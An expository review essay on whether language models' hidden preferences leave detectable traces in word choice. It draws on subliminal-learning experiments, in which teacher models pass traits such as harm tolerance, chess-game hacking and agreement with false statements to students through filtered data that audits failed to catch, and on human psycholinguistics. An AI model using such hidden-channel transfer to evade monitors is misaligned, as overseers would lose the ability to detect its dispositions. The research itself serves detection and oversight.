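# Where a language model's hidden preferences leave statistical traces in its text

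## How a model chooses words, and what a hidden preference could change

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and a selection rule picks one. Training sets those probabilities and can also leave the model with a lasting tendency to favour something, such as an animal, a brand, or a company's profit over a bystander's safety. This tendency can alter the model's wording even in texts on quite different subjects that never mention the tendency. It is much less clear which words change and whether anyone could recognise the tendency from them.

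Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two copies of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B on the same 22 short scenarios with opposite endings. In one scenario, a change carries a 2% chance of injury. One copy learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the other learned to treat 2% as low enough to proceed. On a benchmark of management decisions that set an operational goal against harm to people, the harm-avoiding copy then declined the harmful option in 56% of scenarios and the harm-accepting copy in 25%. The original model declined it in 51%. The two copies scored almost the same on a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, at 74.5% and 74.0%.

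Both copies then solved the same science and mathematics questions, and Tang and Yen kept only correct solutions. At each position in a solution, they gave both copies the preceding text and recorded the word each copy rated most probable. The copies agreed at about 98% of positions. At the remaining 2%, known in the literature as divergence tokens, the harm-accepting copy's top choices included "spread", "how" and "rather", and the harm-avoiding copy's included "hold" and "outcome". These are ordinary words, and seeing one in a physics solution would not make a reader suspect anything about the writer's attitude to injury.

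Other models, however, did pick up some of the preference. Granite-4.1-8B, a smaller model from IBM, avoided harm in 52% of scenarios after training on the harm-avoiding copy's solutions and in 28% after training on the harm-accepting copy's. But when Tang and Yen repeated the procedure with Mistral-Small, a French model, as the source, the two Granite students avoided harm at almost the same rate.

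### Tokens, entropy and surprisal

The pieces of text are tokens: short words, parts of longer words, punctuation marks, line breaks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, about 152,000 in the Qwen2.5 family. Given the text so far, it computes a score for each token, known as a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

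Here z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it across more tokens. The software can then pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). The model computes the next token's probabilities from the text so far, including the token just added, so one different word early on can lead two copies of a model to write quite different sentences.

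The table gives invented probabilities for two positions in a text about heat. For simplicity, only four tokens are possible at each position.

| | Forced position: "Heat flows through the met…" | Open position: "The heat will …" |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token | "al": 0.997 | "spread": 0.40 |
| Second | "als": 0.001 | "travel": 0.30 |
| Third | "re": 0.001 | "move": 0.20 |
| Fourth | "hane": 0.001 | "pass": 0.10 |
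| Entropy | 0.02 nats | 1.28 nats |

At the open position greedy decoding would write "spread" every time. Sampling would write it four times in ten, and "pass" once in ten.

The bottom row gives the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is H = −Σ p_i log p_i, in nats with the natural logarithm and in bits with the logarithm to base 2. As *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) points out, the entropy at a position does not depend on which token the software then draws. Surprisal is −log p for the token that was written. In the table, "spread" has a surprisal of 0.92 nats and "pass" has one of 2.30 nats. The entropy at a position is the average surprisal of the tokens that sampling would produce there.

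In real text, most positions look like the left-hand column. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672 nats, which is slightly less than the entropy of a fair coin toss. Entropy was lowest for word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas, and among the highest for words such as "however", "because" and "suppose". Mathematical writing is tightly constrained, so ordinary prose probably has more positions where several words are plausible.

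High entropy alone does not distinguish a free choice of wording from an unsettled message. After "My favourite animal is the", a model's probabilities may be spread widely because the message itself is unsettled. The choice points that matter here are those where several continuations would serve the same message about equally well, as "spread" and "travel" do in the table.

### What counts as a hidden preference

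A hidden preference is a model's lasting tendency to favour some outcome or thing, which the text under study does not state. A single text cannot show a preference, since every text contains some words and lacks others, so researchers compare the model with a reference model, a matched model without the tendency. A trace is a measurable difference in wording or token frequencies between the two. For example, if the reference model gives "spread" a probability of 0.40 and the other model gives it 0.35 after the same words, that difference is a trace, although one occurrence of "spread" would be very weak evidence of which model wrote the text.

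A comparison with a control model depends heavily on how well the two models are matched. In an early pilot, Tang and Yen trained one model on statements with an undesirable slant and a control model on statements unrelated to safety or personality. Both sets had the same answer format. When the models answered directly, the control reproduced 68% of the shift toward accepting harm, so most of the apparent disposition came from the format. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, guard against a similar error by comparing three models: one without extra training, one trained on text from a source with a preference, and one trained on text from the same source without the preference. The comparison between the two trained models isolates the preference, because training on machine-written text can change a model whatever its source favours.

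This definition doesn't assume that a model feels or intends anything. "Hidden" means that the text doesn't state the preference, whether or not anything is concealing it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) also use "preference" in a behavioural sense, as a disposition to choose one thing over another, and set aside the question of consciousness. They made 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the chosen one. All 20 tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Nobody had installed that tendency for the experiment, whereas most studies of traces use preferences that researchers put in on purpose.

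The mathematics of choice gives some support to the behavioural definition. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that when a model must answer with a single token, its selection rule is exactly the conditional logit model that the economist Daniel McFadden introduced for human choices, with logits in place of utilities. The equivalence covers the choice of one token from a menu of labels, and the paper leaves open whether the same preference governs a long stretch of text.

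### The owl experiment

The idea that unrelated text can carry a preference became prominent mainly through an experiment that Alex Cloud and colleagues released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. They called the effect subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with a preference produces training data, and a "student" model learns from those data.

The experimenter gives the teacher a standing instruction that it loves owls, then a dull task, such as continuing the list "378, 232, 489, 550" with more three-digit numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The experimenter then trains a fresh copy of the original model, without the owl instruction, on the remaining lists, and asks this student for its favourite animal in many different phrasings. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe this procedure in detail in *Subliminal Learning is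 a LoRA Artifact* and repeat it with other animals.

*LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's press summary of the *Nature* paper, reports that student models named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher without a favourite. Gisler and colleagues report a rise of 48 percentage points for a preference for owls passed on through number lists. Preferences also passed to students through computer code, and students trained on number lists from a teacher with broadly harmful behaviour gave harmful answers.

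The transfer depended on a shared starting model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, note that the owl preference passed between copies of one base model but not from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to a Qwen model. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues makes this plausible. If teacher and student start from the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), then one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher, whatever its content, moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, or at least not away from them. The theorem gives only the direction of the step, not how much of the trait transfers, as Madl (2026) observes in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*. It also fits a teacher with altered weights better than one that has only been given an instruction. For teachers given an instruction, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues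 (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the instruction shifts the model's internal activity in a direction whose side effects on number lists are largely specific to that model.

Later work suggests that the effect is both more fragile and more far-reaching than it first appeared. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small add-on to the student's weights, a common shortcut called LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training and in 13% without it, compared with 9% for the untrained model. Dubiński and colleagues used only number lists to pass on a tendency to cheat at chess. Their students tried to hack the game in 58% of episodes, compared with 11% for the original model.

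Nief and colleagues also varied how the teacher picked its tokens. A preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most probable token, and one for eagles when it sampled more freely. They suggest that some preferences change which token is most probable, while others change the probabilities of lower-ranked tokens, which appear in the text only when the teacher samples. If so, counting the positions where the most probable token changes would miss part of the trace.

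### Three claims about where a preference shows

These experiments invite a conjecture that consists of three separate claims.

**Preferences show where there is choice.** The softmax formula gives this claim some initial support. Suppose a disposition multiplies the weight of the second most likely token by 1.5. At the open position in the table, "travel" rises from 30% to 39% and overtakes "spread", which falls to 35%. At the forced position, "als" rises from 0.1% to 0.15%, so nearly every reader would still see "metal". But this calculation assumes the same multiplier at both positions. A disposition could instead strongly affect a few tokens and leave most open positions unchanged.

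**Choice can be located in advance.** This claim holds if somebody could mark the positions likely to carry a preference before seeing the model that has it, using either the reference model's entropy or a theory of how people choose among wordings. Linguists have such theories, for instance about when English speakers say or omit "that". No known study has directly tested whether one of these theories predicts which tokens carry a model's preference, so the evidence for this claim comes from related results.

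**An observer can read the preference there.** This is the claim with practical stakes, because a monitor that checks an AI agent's written reasoning would have to rely on such readings. It can be false even if the other two claims are true. A preference might appear exactly where theory predicts and still be too faint to identify in any text of realistic length. An observer might also be able to identify it across a million words without knowing which positions carried it.

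A student model may learn a preference from traces in its teacher's text that no reader or statistical test could detect, so successful subliminal learning doesn't show that an observer could find them. The student starts from the teacher's own weights, and its training adds up tiny regularities over thousands of examples. Gisler and colleagues had a dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects, and the student's preference for dolphins rose 19 points above that of a student with a neutral teacher. Two AI judges and a keyword filter had checked the paraphrases. The most suggestive word found afterwards was "wave", which occurred five times, against once in the neutral set, always appropriately for the sentence. Gisler and colleagues ran no formal statistical test on the word counts, so their result shows that inspection finds little, but not how much a better test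 could find. Madl reports a harder case, in which students picked up a tendency to agree with users' false statements and four different audits failed to detect it in two model families.

Observers who have more than the text are better at detecting hidden preferences. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, trained student models on several kinds of data from one teacher and looked for the change in weights that all the students shared. When they amplified that change, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers on other topics. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, identified nearly every student's trait from that student's weights alone. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that searches for the prompt that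 would make a model best fit a suspect set of preference data. For almost all the models tested, at least one search in three produced a prompt from which a second model could often guess the hidden trait. All these methods use a model to detect the trait, and none shows that it could be read in the words themselves.

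## Studies of human speech: where speakers have a choice and what decides it

A theory of how people choose among wordings might show where to look for a model's hidden preference before anyone has examined the model. Linguists have tested such theories mainly on small, optional features of speech. An English speaker can say "I know that you left" or "I know you left", "he is" or "he's", "gave her a book" or "gave a book to her", with little change in meaning. Jaeger (2010), in *Redundancy and reduction*, calls such positions choice points. The term fits a language model as well as a person, because "choice" here means only that the language offers several ways to put the message, whether or not the decision is conscious.

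The two main explanations for these choices are uniform information density, in which speakers prefer the wording that spreads information evenly across the utterance, and availability-based production, in which the choice depends on which words they can retrieve in time.

### Uniform information density

According to this hypothesis, speakers who can put a message in several ways prefer the one that spreads its information most evenly. Information here means surprisal, usually measured in bits, so each halving of a word's probability adds one bit. One argument for an even spread is based on modeling speech as a noisy channel of limited capacity. Listeners may miss part of a burst that exceeds the capacity, and a stretch far below it wastes time. Another argument is based on the assumption that the effort of processing a word grows faster than its surprisal. If effort grew with the square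 of surprisal, two words of 7 bits and 1 bit would take 50 units of effort, while two words of 4 bits each would take only 32, though both pairs carry 8 bits.

"How big is the family (that) you cook for?" is an example from Levy and Jaeger, in *Speakers optimize information density through syntactic reduction*. If the speaker leaves out "that", the word "you" tells the listener two things at once: a relative clause has begun, and its subject is "you". The two surprisals add up:

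−log₂ P(you | context) = −log₂ P(clause | context) − log₂ P(you | clause, context)

The table works this out with invented probabilities for two contexts. For simplicity it ignores the information in the speaker's decision to use "that".

| | "the family (that) you …" | "the way (that) you …" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a relative clause comes next | 1/16 (4 bits) | 1/2 (1 bit) |
| Probability that the clause starts with "you" | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/8 (3 bits) |
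| Without "that": surprisal of "you" | 7 bits | 4 bits |
| With "that": surprisal of "that", then of "you" | 4 bits, then 3 bits | 1 bit, then 3 bits |

After "the family", adding "that" lowers the peak from 7 bits to 4, so speakers should tend to include it. After "the way", the peak is already low and "that" would carry very little information, so speakers should tend to leave it out.

Levy and Jaeger tested this prediction on 3,452 relative clauses from Switchboard, a collection of American telephone conversations. A word can look improbable straight after a noun because speakers usually put "that" in between, so Levy and Jaeger deleted every optional "that" from the collection before estimating the probabilities. Speakers had used "that" more often where the next word would otherwise have been more surprising. In a separate analysis that controlled for clause length, speech rate, hesitations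 and other known influences, the predictability of the relative clause still helped to explain whether speakers used "that".

Jaeger's later study, also based on Switchboard, looks at the clauses that follow verbs such as "think" and "know". He estimated the surprisal of a clause from how often each verb takes one. The table lists some of the verbs, with surprisals calculated from the shares in the second column.

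| Verb | Share of uses with a clause | Surprisal of the clause | Clauses with "that" |
|---|---|---|---|
| think | 64% | 0.6 bits | 11% |
| guess | 61% | 0.7 bits | 1% |
| believe | 42% | 1.3 bits | 38% |
| decide | 29% | 1.8 bits | 40% |
| find | 18% | 2.5 bits | 68% |
| remember | 14% | 2.8 bits | 10% |
| agree | 10% | 3.3 bits | 74% |

"Remember" breaks the pattern, and the raw percentages also reflect other influences, such as clause length. Jaeger therefore fitted a statistical model to all 6,716 clauses that included these influences along with surprisal. Each additional unit of surprisal multiplied the odds of "that" by about 1.6, and surprisal was the strongest single predictor. However, the finding relies on a few very common verbs. When Jaeger removed the five most frequent, only 1,215 clauses remained and the effect was no longer statistically significant, although it was in the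 same direction.

The model also left much of the variation unexplained, scoring 0.34 on a measure of fit whose maximum is 1. Surprisal contributed about 0.05 of that score, and the habits of individual speakers about 0.01. Influences that Jaeger didn't measure could therefore explain much of the variation, but a speaker's lasting tendency to use or omit "that" seems to explain little of it.

### Availability-based production

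On the availability account, speakers say words as soon as they have retrieved them, provided the words fit the sentence so far. If the next important word isn't ready, an optional word can fill the gap, and "that" is nearly always ready. For example, a speaker who already has "you" in mind says "the family you cook for", while one who is still searching for someone's name says "the family that …" and gains a moment to find it.

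*Effect of ambiguity and lexical availability on syntactic and lexical production* (Ferreira and Dell, 2000) reports six experiments with sentences such as "The coach knew (that) you missed practice". Participants left out "that" more often when the words after it repeated earlier words in the sentence or had appeared in a recall cue. They did not consistently include "that" where leaving it out could briefly mislead a listener, who might take "The coach knew you" as a complete sentence.

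Jaeger's data from telephone conversations support both points. A pause just before the clause roughly tripled the odds of "that", whereas a possible misreading made no clear difference. Real misreadings may be too rare to matter, since 773 of the 1,012 potentially misleading clauses became clear almost at once.

Availability also affects the order of phrases. *Syntactic Effects of Information Availability in Sentence Production* (Bock and Irwin, 1980) reports two experiments in which speakers tended to mention information earlier in a sentence if it had already come up, especially if they could reuse the same word. A well-known choice of order is the dative alternation, where speakers can say either "gave her a book" or "gave a book to her". In 2007 the linguist Joan Bresnan and colleagues modelled this choice as probabilistic, with the odds depending on many properties of the two phrases,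 such as whether a phrase refers to a living being, whether it is a pronoun, how long it is, and whether the listener already knows what it refers to.

Some of these regularities may be conventions of a community as well as effects of what is easiest to say at the moment. Jaeger reports that Bresnan and Jennifer Hay found that speakers of both New Zealand and American English tend to put living beings first, but to different degrees, and that the tendency in New Zealand changed over time. A language model can learn conventions of this kind from text, even though it doesn't need to fill time as a speaker does while searching for a name.

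In the psychologist Maryellen MacDonald's account of speech production, people put easy words first, reuse sentence patterns they have recently used, and avoid interference between similar words. Jaeger's data contain weak signs of the last two. Speakers were slightly more likely to say "that" if the previous such clause had contained it, and less likely if the next word was also "that", as in "I believe that that paint is what I need". Neither effect reached significance in the main analysis. If language models also repeat their own patterns, ten uses of "that" in one text would be weaker evidence of a disposition than ten uses in separate texts.

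### Mandarin classifiers: a case where the accounts conflict

English "that" is a poor way to test the two accounts against each other because they usually predict the same choice. An unexpected clause carries more information, and its first word probably takes longer to retrieve, so both accounts predict "that". In *Availability-Based Production Predicts Speakers' Real-time Choices of Mandarin Classifiers*, Zhan and Levy (2019) found a construction for which the accounts make opposite predictions.

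A Mandarin speaker who counts objects has to put a classifier between the number and the noun. "Three computers" can be "san tai diannao", with a classifier for machines, or "san ge diannao", with a general classifier that goes with almost any noun, and the meaning is practically the same. Hearing "tai" rules out most nouns and so makes "diannao" less surprising. Uniform information density therefore predicts that speakers will use the specific classifier more often before rare or unexpected nouns. Availability-based production predicts that they will use "ge" more often before those nouns, because "ge" is always available, while a speaker can choose a specific classifier only after retrieving at least part of the noun's meaning.

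Thirty-six native speakers described pictures of two to four identical objects. For one group, recording started 50 milliseconds after the picture appeared and ended after five seconds. For the other, it started only after three seconds, which left time to plan. Speakers used "ge" more often with rarer nouns (p < 0.001), and this held in both groups. They also used it more often under time pressure (p < 0.05). The frequency of the specific classifier made no detectable difference, so speakers weren't merely avoiding rare classifiers.

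The availability account therefore predicted the choice correctly, and uniform information density did not. However, the participants were speaking to a recording device, and Zhan and Levy suggest that speakers might spread information evenly only when they have a real listener. Their earlier study of online news articles partly addresses this objection, because journalists write for readers and they also used fewer specific classifiers before less predictable nouns. The news result is also more relevant to language models, which learn mostly from written text.

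### Choosing among many paraphrases

The studies so far compare two variants that linguists chose beforehand. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair, 2026) compares what people said with a much larger set of things they could have said.

The study distinguishes two sets of alternatives. After "My boss confirmed", a speaker who wants to convey a harsh verdict might continue "that we were completely irrational" or "we were wildly off the mark". These alternatives are goal-directed because they convey the same message. The goal-agnostic set contains anything that would make sense in the context, such as "that the meeting has been rescheduled". The same distinction applies to a language model's probabilities, which may be spread over different wordings of one message or over different messages.

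Utting and colleagues took 309 sentences from Switchboard and cut each one off after the main verb. They had GPT-4o write alternative endings and used the much smaller GPT-2 to compute how surprising each ending was. If people simply minimise some quantity, their own ending should score lower on it than every alternative. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which it did.

| Cost | Among paraphrases | Among all plausible endings |
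|---|---|---|
| Total surprisal | 53.4% | 15.2% |
| Unevenness between neighbouring words | 34.1% | 16.2% |
| Unevenness across the whole utterance | 24.1% | 19.3% |
| Length in words | 28.6% | 26.6% |
| Chance | 16.5% | 7.2% |

People chose the least surprising of the available paraphrases in more than half the cases, over three times the chance rate. Evenness predicted their choices less well. In a second analysis, which compared endings in pairs, the effect of surprisal was about seven times stronger among paraphrases than among all plausible endings. Utting and colleagues interpret this as a matter of effort for speakers, who produce familiar sequences almost automatically but need more control for unusual ones.

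The size of the effect may depend partly on the method. GPT-4o had to write at least ten different paraphrases of each ending, which could have made some of them unnatural and the human version ordinary by comparison. However, the generated endings as a whole were not significantly more surprising than the human ones. The study also covers only one kind of choice point, the position after the main verb, in one English collection.

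### Doubts about uniformity

Uniform information density is hard to test partly because "uniform" has several meanings. Suppose the words of one sentence carry 2, 2, 6 and 6 bits, and those of another carry 2, 6, 2 and 6. Both sentences vary equally around their average of 4 bits. But the average squared jump between neighbouring words is 5.3 in the first and 16 in the second, so the first is more uniform by that measure. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) compared several such measures against reading times and people's judgements of whether a sentence is acceptable. Uneven sentences tended to be less acceptable, and the average surprisal of the whole language seemed to be a better reference point than that of the sentence or document. These results support some version of the hypothesis, but they concern readers' reactions rather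 than speakers' choices.

An older argument for uniformity has weaker support. In 2002 Dmitriy Genzel and Eugene Charniak proposed that the average information per word stays constant through a document once a reader takes all the earlier text into account. They lacked models that could use long contexts, so they tested the idea only indirectly. *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (Verma, Tomlin and Klein, 2023) tested it with GPT-2 on two English news collections and one Arabic one. Average surprisal fell sharply at the start of documents and then followed a different course in each collection. Verma and colleagues point out that this doesn't refute uniform information density, because human readers may use earlier text less completely than a language model does.

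The measurement also depends on the context given to the measuring model. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) reports that, in image captions in 30 languages, surprisal was more evenly spread when the model was given the picture than when it had only the words. Similarly, a word in a language model's output may look surprising to an observer who has only the text, yet be quite predictable from the model's instructions.

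Another objection is that sentences with and without "that" may differ in meaning. *What Does That Mean?* proposes that the use of "that" is linked to epistemic authority, roughly a person's standing to vouch for a claim. Other linguists have argued that "I think" without "that" often works as a hedge and hardly introduces a clause at all. Jaeger removed the phrases most likely to work this way, such as "I guess" and "you know", and still found the effect of surprisal in the remaining 3,033 clauses. So meaning doesn't explain the whole pattern, but even "that" may express some of a speaker's attitude.

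### Which positions in a model's text should be open

*Signal Smoothing and Syntactic Choices* describes how speakers can adjust the flow of information without changing their wording, by stretching syllables or adding "uhm" where information is dense. A model writing text can do this only through words and punctuation. If the studies above also apply to model-written text, they suggest that a model should have a choice of wording at the following positions.

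| Kind of position | Example | What should influence the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Optional words | "the family (that) you cook for" | How predictable the next phrase is |
| Short and full forms | "he's" or "he is" | How predictable the shortened word is |
| Near-synonyms | "spread" or "travel" | How usual each word is in the context |
| Order of phrases | "gave her a book" or "gave a book to her" | What the text has already mentioned, and length |
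| Connectives | "because", "since" or a new sentence | How expected the link between the ideas is |
| Hedges | "probably", "it seems" or nothing | Ease, but also the writer's confidence |

Names, numerical results, the later parts of a word and obligatory grammar should leave no choice, because the message or the language allows only one continuation. Once a solution has reached "x = 12", the writer can't replace 12 with a more convenient number.

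The evidence for these predictions is strongest for optional words. *The Role of UID for the Usage of Verb Phrase Ellipsis* lists studies that applied uniform information density to English discourse markers, articles in German newspapers and Japanese case markers. In a production task, *Predictable Words Are More Likely to Be Omitted in Fragments* found that people tend to drop predictable words and to add optional ones that make the next word easier to predict. Of all the predicted cases, the Mandarin classifiers come closest to a choice between near-synonyms. The prediction for hedges is an extrapolation, and a hedge usually changes the message a little. In language models, the entropy measurements by Wang, Yu and colleagues partly fit the table, but the high entropy at "however" could also reflect uncertainty about which argument comes next.

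Speakers may nearly always choose the same option even where grammar allows two. English makes "that" optional after both "guess" and "decide", but the speakers Jaeger studied used it in 1% of clauses after "guess" and 40% after "decide". A model with the same habits would have almost as little choice after "guess" as it has in a word ending. A useful list of choice points would therefore have to grade them by how evenly usage is split between the alternatives.

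The choice of a single token can also account for most of the difference between two phrasings. Once a model has written "gave", its next token largely settles whether it continues with "her a book" or "a book to her".

### What ease and efficiency leave open

These theories explain choices by what is easy to say or efficient to transmit. Neither contains a term for what the speaker wants to happen in the world. The choice rule that Utting and colleagues use shows where such a term could go. In their model, the probability of a wording a is proportional to exp(−αC(a)), where C is its cost and α measures how strongly the speaker responds to cost. Suppose that a preference adds a value V(a) to each wording. The log-odds of choosing a over b are then

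α(C(b) − C(a)) + V(a) − V(b)

A weak preference can tip the choice between two wordings that are about equally easy and efficient, but it hardly changes which one appears when one is much easier or more efficient than the other. A strong preference could outweigh that difference. The added preference term is an extrapolation from the published model, which assumes that all the paraphrases serve the speaker's goal equally well.

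The formula also suggests that a choice of wording is not enough for a preference to show, because a preference changes the odds only if it favours one wording over the other. A wish to avoid injury might plausibly favour "hold" over "proceed", but it gives no reason to favour "the family that you cook for" over "the family you cook for". The theories can explain why the position before "you" is open, but not why a liking for owls or a tolerance of risk should affect it. If experiments do find traces on words such as "that", they must have another cause, such as side effects of how a model stores its preferences.

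We also don't know how much a theory of human choice adds to a language model's own probabilities. A model trained on human text should already have learned that "that" is rare after "guess", whatever the reason. Wei, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *A Cognitive Regularizer for Language Modeling*, trained small models with an extra penalty for uneven surprisal. The penalty improved prediction slightly in all ten languages tested, but it helped most where training text was scarce. On the largest English collection, of 103 million tokens, the gain was not significant. Today's models learn from far more text, so they have probably already learned most of any tendency toward even surprisal in it.

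The theories could still help separate uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about the message, which entropy alone cannot do. A researcher could use a reference model to generate many continuations at each position, group those that express the same message, and measure how evenly the probability is spread within each group. The researcher could then compare the reference model with a copy that has a hidden preference. If the theories are useful, the two models should differ more often at positions with a real choice of wording than at other positions of equal entropy. No known study has made this comparison. Utting and colleagues propose extending their method to the dative alternation and to positions of high entropy, but only to study human speakers.

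## Studies of human wording: what optional choices reveal about attitudes

Social psychologists have studied how a speaker's attitude to the subject affects wording, which theories of ease and efficiency leave out. They typically give people the same facts, vary what those people expect or favour, and compare their wording.

### Half full or half empty

People can react differently to logically equivalent descriptions. For example, they rate ground beef more highly when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat". Psychologists call this a framing effect and long treated it as an error in reasoning. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that it need not be an error, because a listener also learns from the speaker's choice of description. If speakers who hold a certain belief use one description more often, hearing that description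 is evidence that the speaker holds that belief.

Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* describes one of the experiments in more detail. Participants rolled a die six times. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. Some dice were weighted so that the rare colour came up more often than expected. When the result was three black and three white, 83% of participants reported the number of blacks when black was the rare colour, but only 36% did so when black was the common one. Speakers tend to name whatever has exceeded the level they take as normal, which Sher and McKenzie call the reference point.

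Listeners respond to this regularity. Other participants had a full glass of water and an empty one, and had to pour from one into the other and hand over "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Those who heard "half-empty" more often handed over the glass that had started full. Afterwards, participants did not know what the experiment had been about.

Attitudes had a similar effect. Participants read about either a brilliant or an incompetent research team, both with the same record, and were much more likely to report that record as a success rate if the team was brilliant.

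A further experiment comes closest to a hidden preference. Participants considered two programmes for a disease that threatens 600 people. One would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Participants read all the outcomes in full, said which programme they preferred, and then described both to an imaginary committee by choosing between "be saved" and "die". Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it by the number saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. However, nearly everyone described the gamble in the same way, so the preference showed only in how they described the certain option. Sher and McKenzie present the result as preliminary. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) still call it only suggestive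 for choices between a certain and a risky option.

The glass experiment has been replicated in another language, with a smaller effect. Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, told 200 Japanese adults about a glass that had been either empty or full and was now at half its capacity. The effect size was 0.42 (0.5 counts as medium), near the bottom of the 0.41 to 1.37 range found in the earlier study they followed. In a second experiment, participants estimated the water in a picture of another glass before describing the half-filled one. The picture still influenced their wording, but none of the 89 people whose wording matched the prediction gave it as a reason.

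The table also shows how well an observer could guess the speaker's situation from one choice of words. The last column is calculated from the other two and assumes the two situations are equally common.

| Wording | Used in one situation | Used in the other | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Black three out of six" | 83% (black is rare) | 36% (black is common) | 74% |
| "Saved", for the certain option | 81% (speaker prefers it) | 48% (speaker prefers the gamble) | 67% |
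| "Half full", after a story | 40% (glass was empty) | 21% (glass was full) | 60% |
| "Half full", after a picture | 52% (nearly empty glass) | 33% (nearly full glass) | 59% |

Random guessing would be right half the time. Most Japanese participants said "half empty" after either story, so an observer unaware of this habit would read too much into the phrase.

Word order can also suggest a belief to readers. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 597 American adults read a report that girls and boys did equally well at mathematics. The report said either that girls do as well as boys or that boys do as well as girls. Among participants who did not later name this comparison as an influence on their judgement, 77% judged boys naturally more skilled after the first version and 35% after the second. Among the majority who did name it, the figures were 51% and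 29%.

In a separate task, participants matched a fictional journalist's beliefs to the order in which the journalist would name two groups. The predicted answer was that a journalist who thinks one group superior would name it second. Participants gave this answer 76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This is evidence that readers draw that inference, but not that real writers with the stereotype choose that order.

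People also consider why a speaker might have chosen a description. In six experiments with 1,211 participants, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, found that framing effects consistently shrank when speaker and listener were competitors, but only occasionally when the speaker had little freedom to choose the wording.

### Describing one's own group and others

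A writer can report the same act at several levels of abstraction. *Increasing Group Entitativity* (Rubini, Moscatelli and Palmonari, 2007) explains the four-level scale that most of this research uses. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of word | Example |
|---|---|
| Verb for a visible act (most concrete) | "Anna gave a stranger her umbrella" |
| Verb that interprets the act | "Anna helped a stranger" |
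| Verb for a state of mind | "Anna cares about strangers" |
| Adjective (most abstract) | "Anna is kind" |

Abstract descriptions of an act suggest a stable character, while concrete ones suggest a single event. The social psychologist Anne Maass and her colleagues predicted that people would describe their own group's good acts and other groups' bad acts more abstractly than their own group's bad acts and other groups' good ones, a pattern they called the linguistic intergroup bias. *Language use in intergroup contexts* (Maass, 1989) reports this pattern both when participants chose from descriptions at set levels of abstraction and when they wrote their own.

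The bias could come from favouritism or from expectation, since people usually expect better of their own group. *Linguistic intergroup bias* (Maass, 1995) separated the two by asking 151 northern and southern Italians to describe behaviour that did or did not fit regional stereotypes. They described the expected behaviour more abstractly, whether it was good or bad. Favouritism seems to matter as well. In Maass's *Linguistic intergroup bias: Evidence for in-group-protective motivation*, hunters and environmentalists, as well as northern and southern Italians, showed a stronger bias when the experimenters had threatened their group's identity. An abstract description is therefore ambiguous evidence of a preference, because the writer may only have found the behaviour typical.

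Word choice also depends on the reader. In *On the different uses of linguistic abstractness* (2003), Fiedler, Bluemke and colleagues had 75 students in Heidelberg and Trier write about East Germans to a fictional Swede who either liked or disliked them. The students used more abstract words for typical behaviour, as the expectation account predicts. But they also used more abstract words when their message contradicted the Swede's attitude, apparently because the message needed more explanation. A writer's score would therefore change with the reader even if the writer's opinion stayed the same.

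Maass (1996), in *Implicit Versus Explicit Strategies of Out-Group Discrimination*, suggests that people find it harder to control how abstract their wording is than to divide rewards fairly between groups. If so, the level of abstraction could expose a prejudice that someone is trying to hide. According to *The Negation Bias in Stereotype Maintenance* (2019), people in all five languages tested use more negations, such as "not stupid" instead of "smart", for behaviour that contradicts a stereotype. Schmidtke and Kuperman (2024), in *A psycholinguistic study of intergroup bias and its cultural propagation*, found in online experiments that people chose more positive words for their own group, especially after reading negative descriptions of it.

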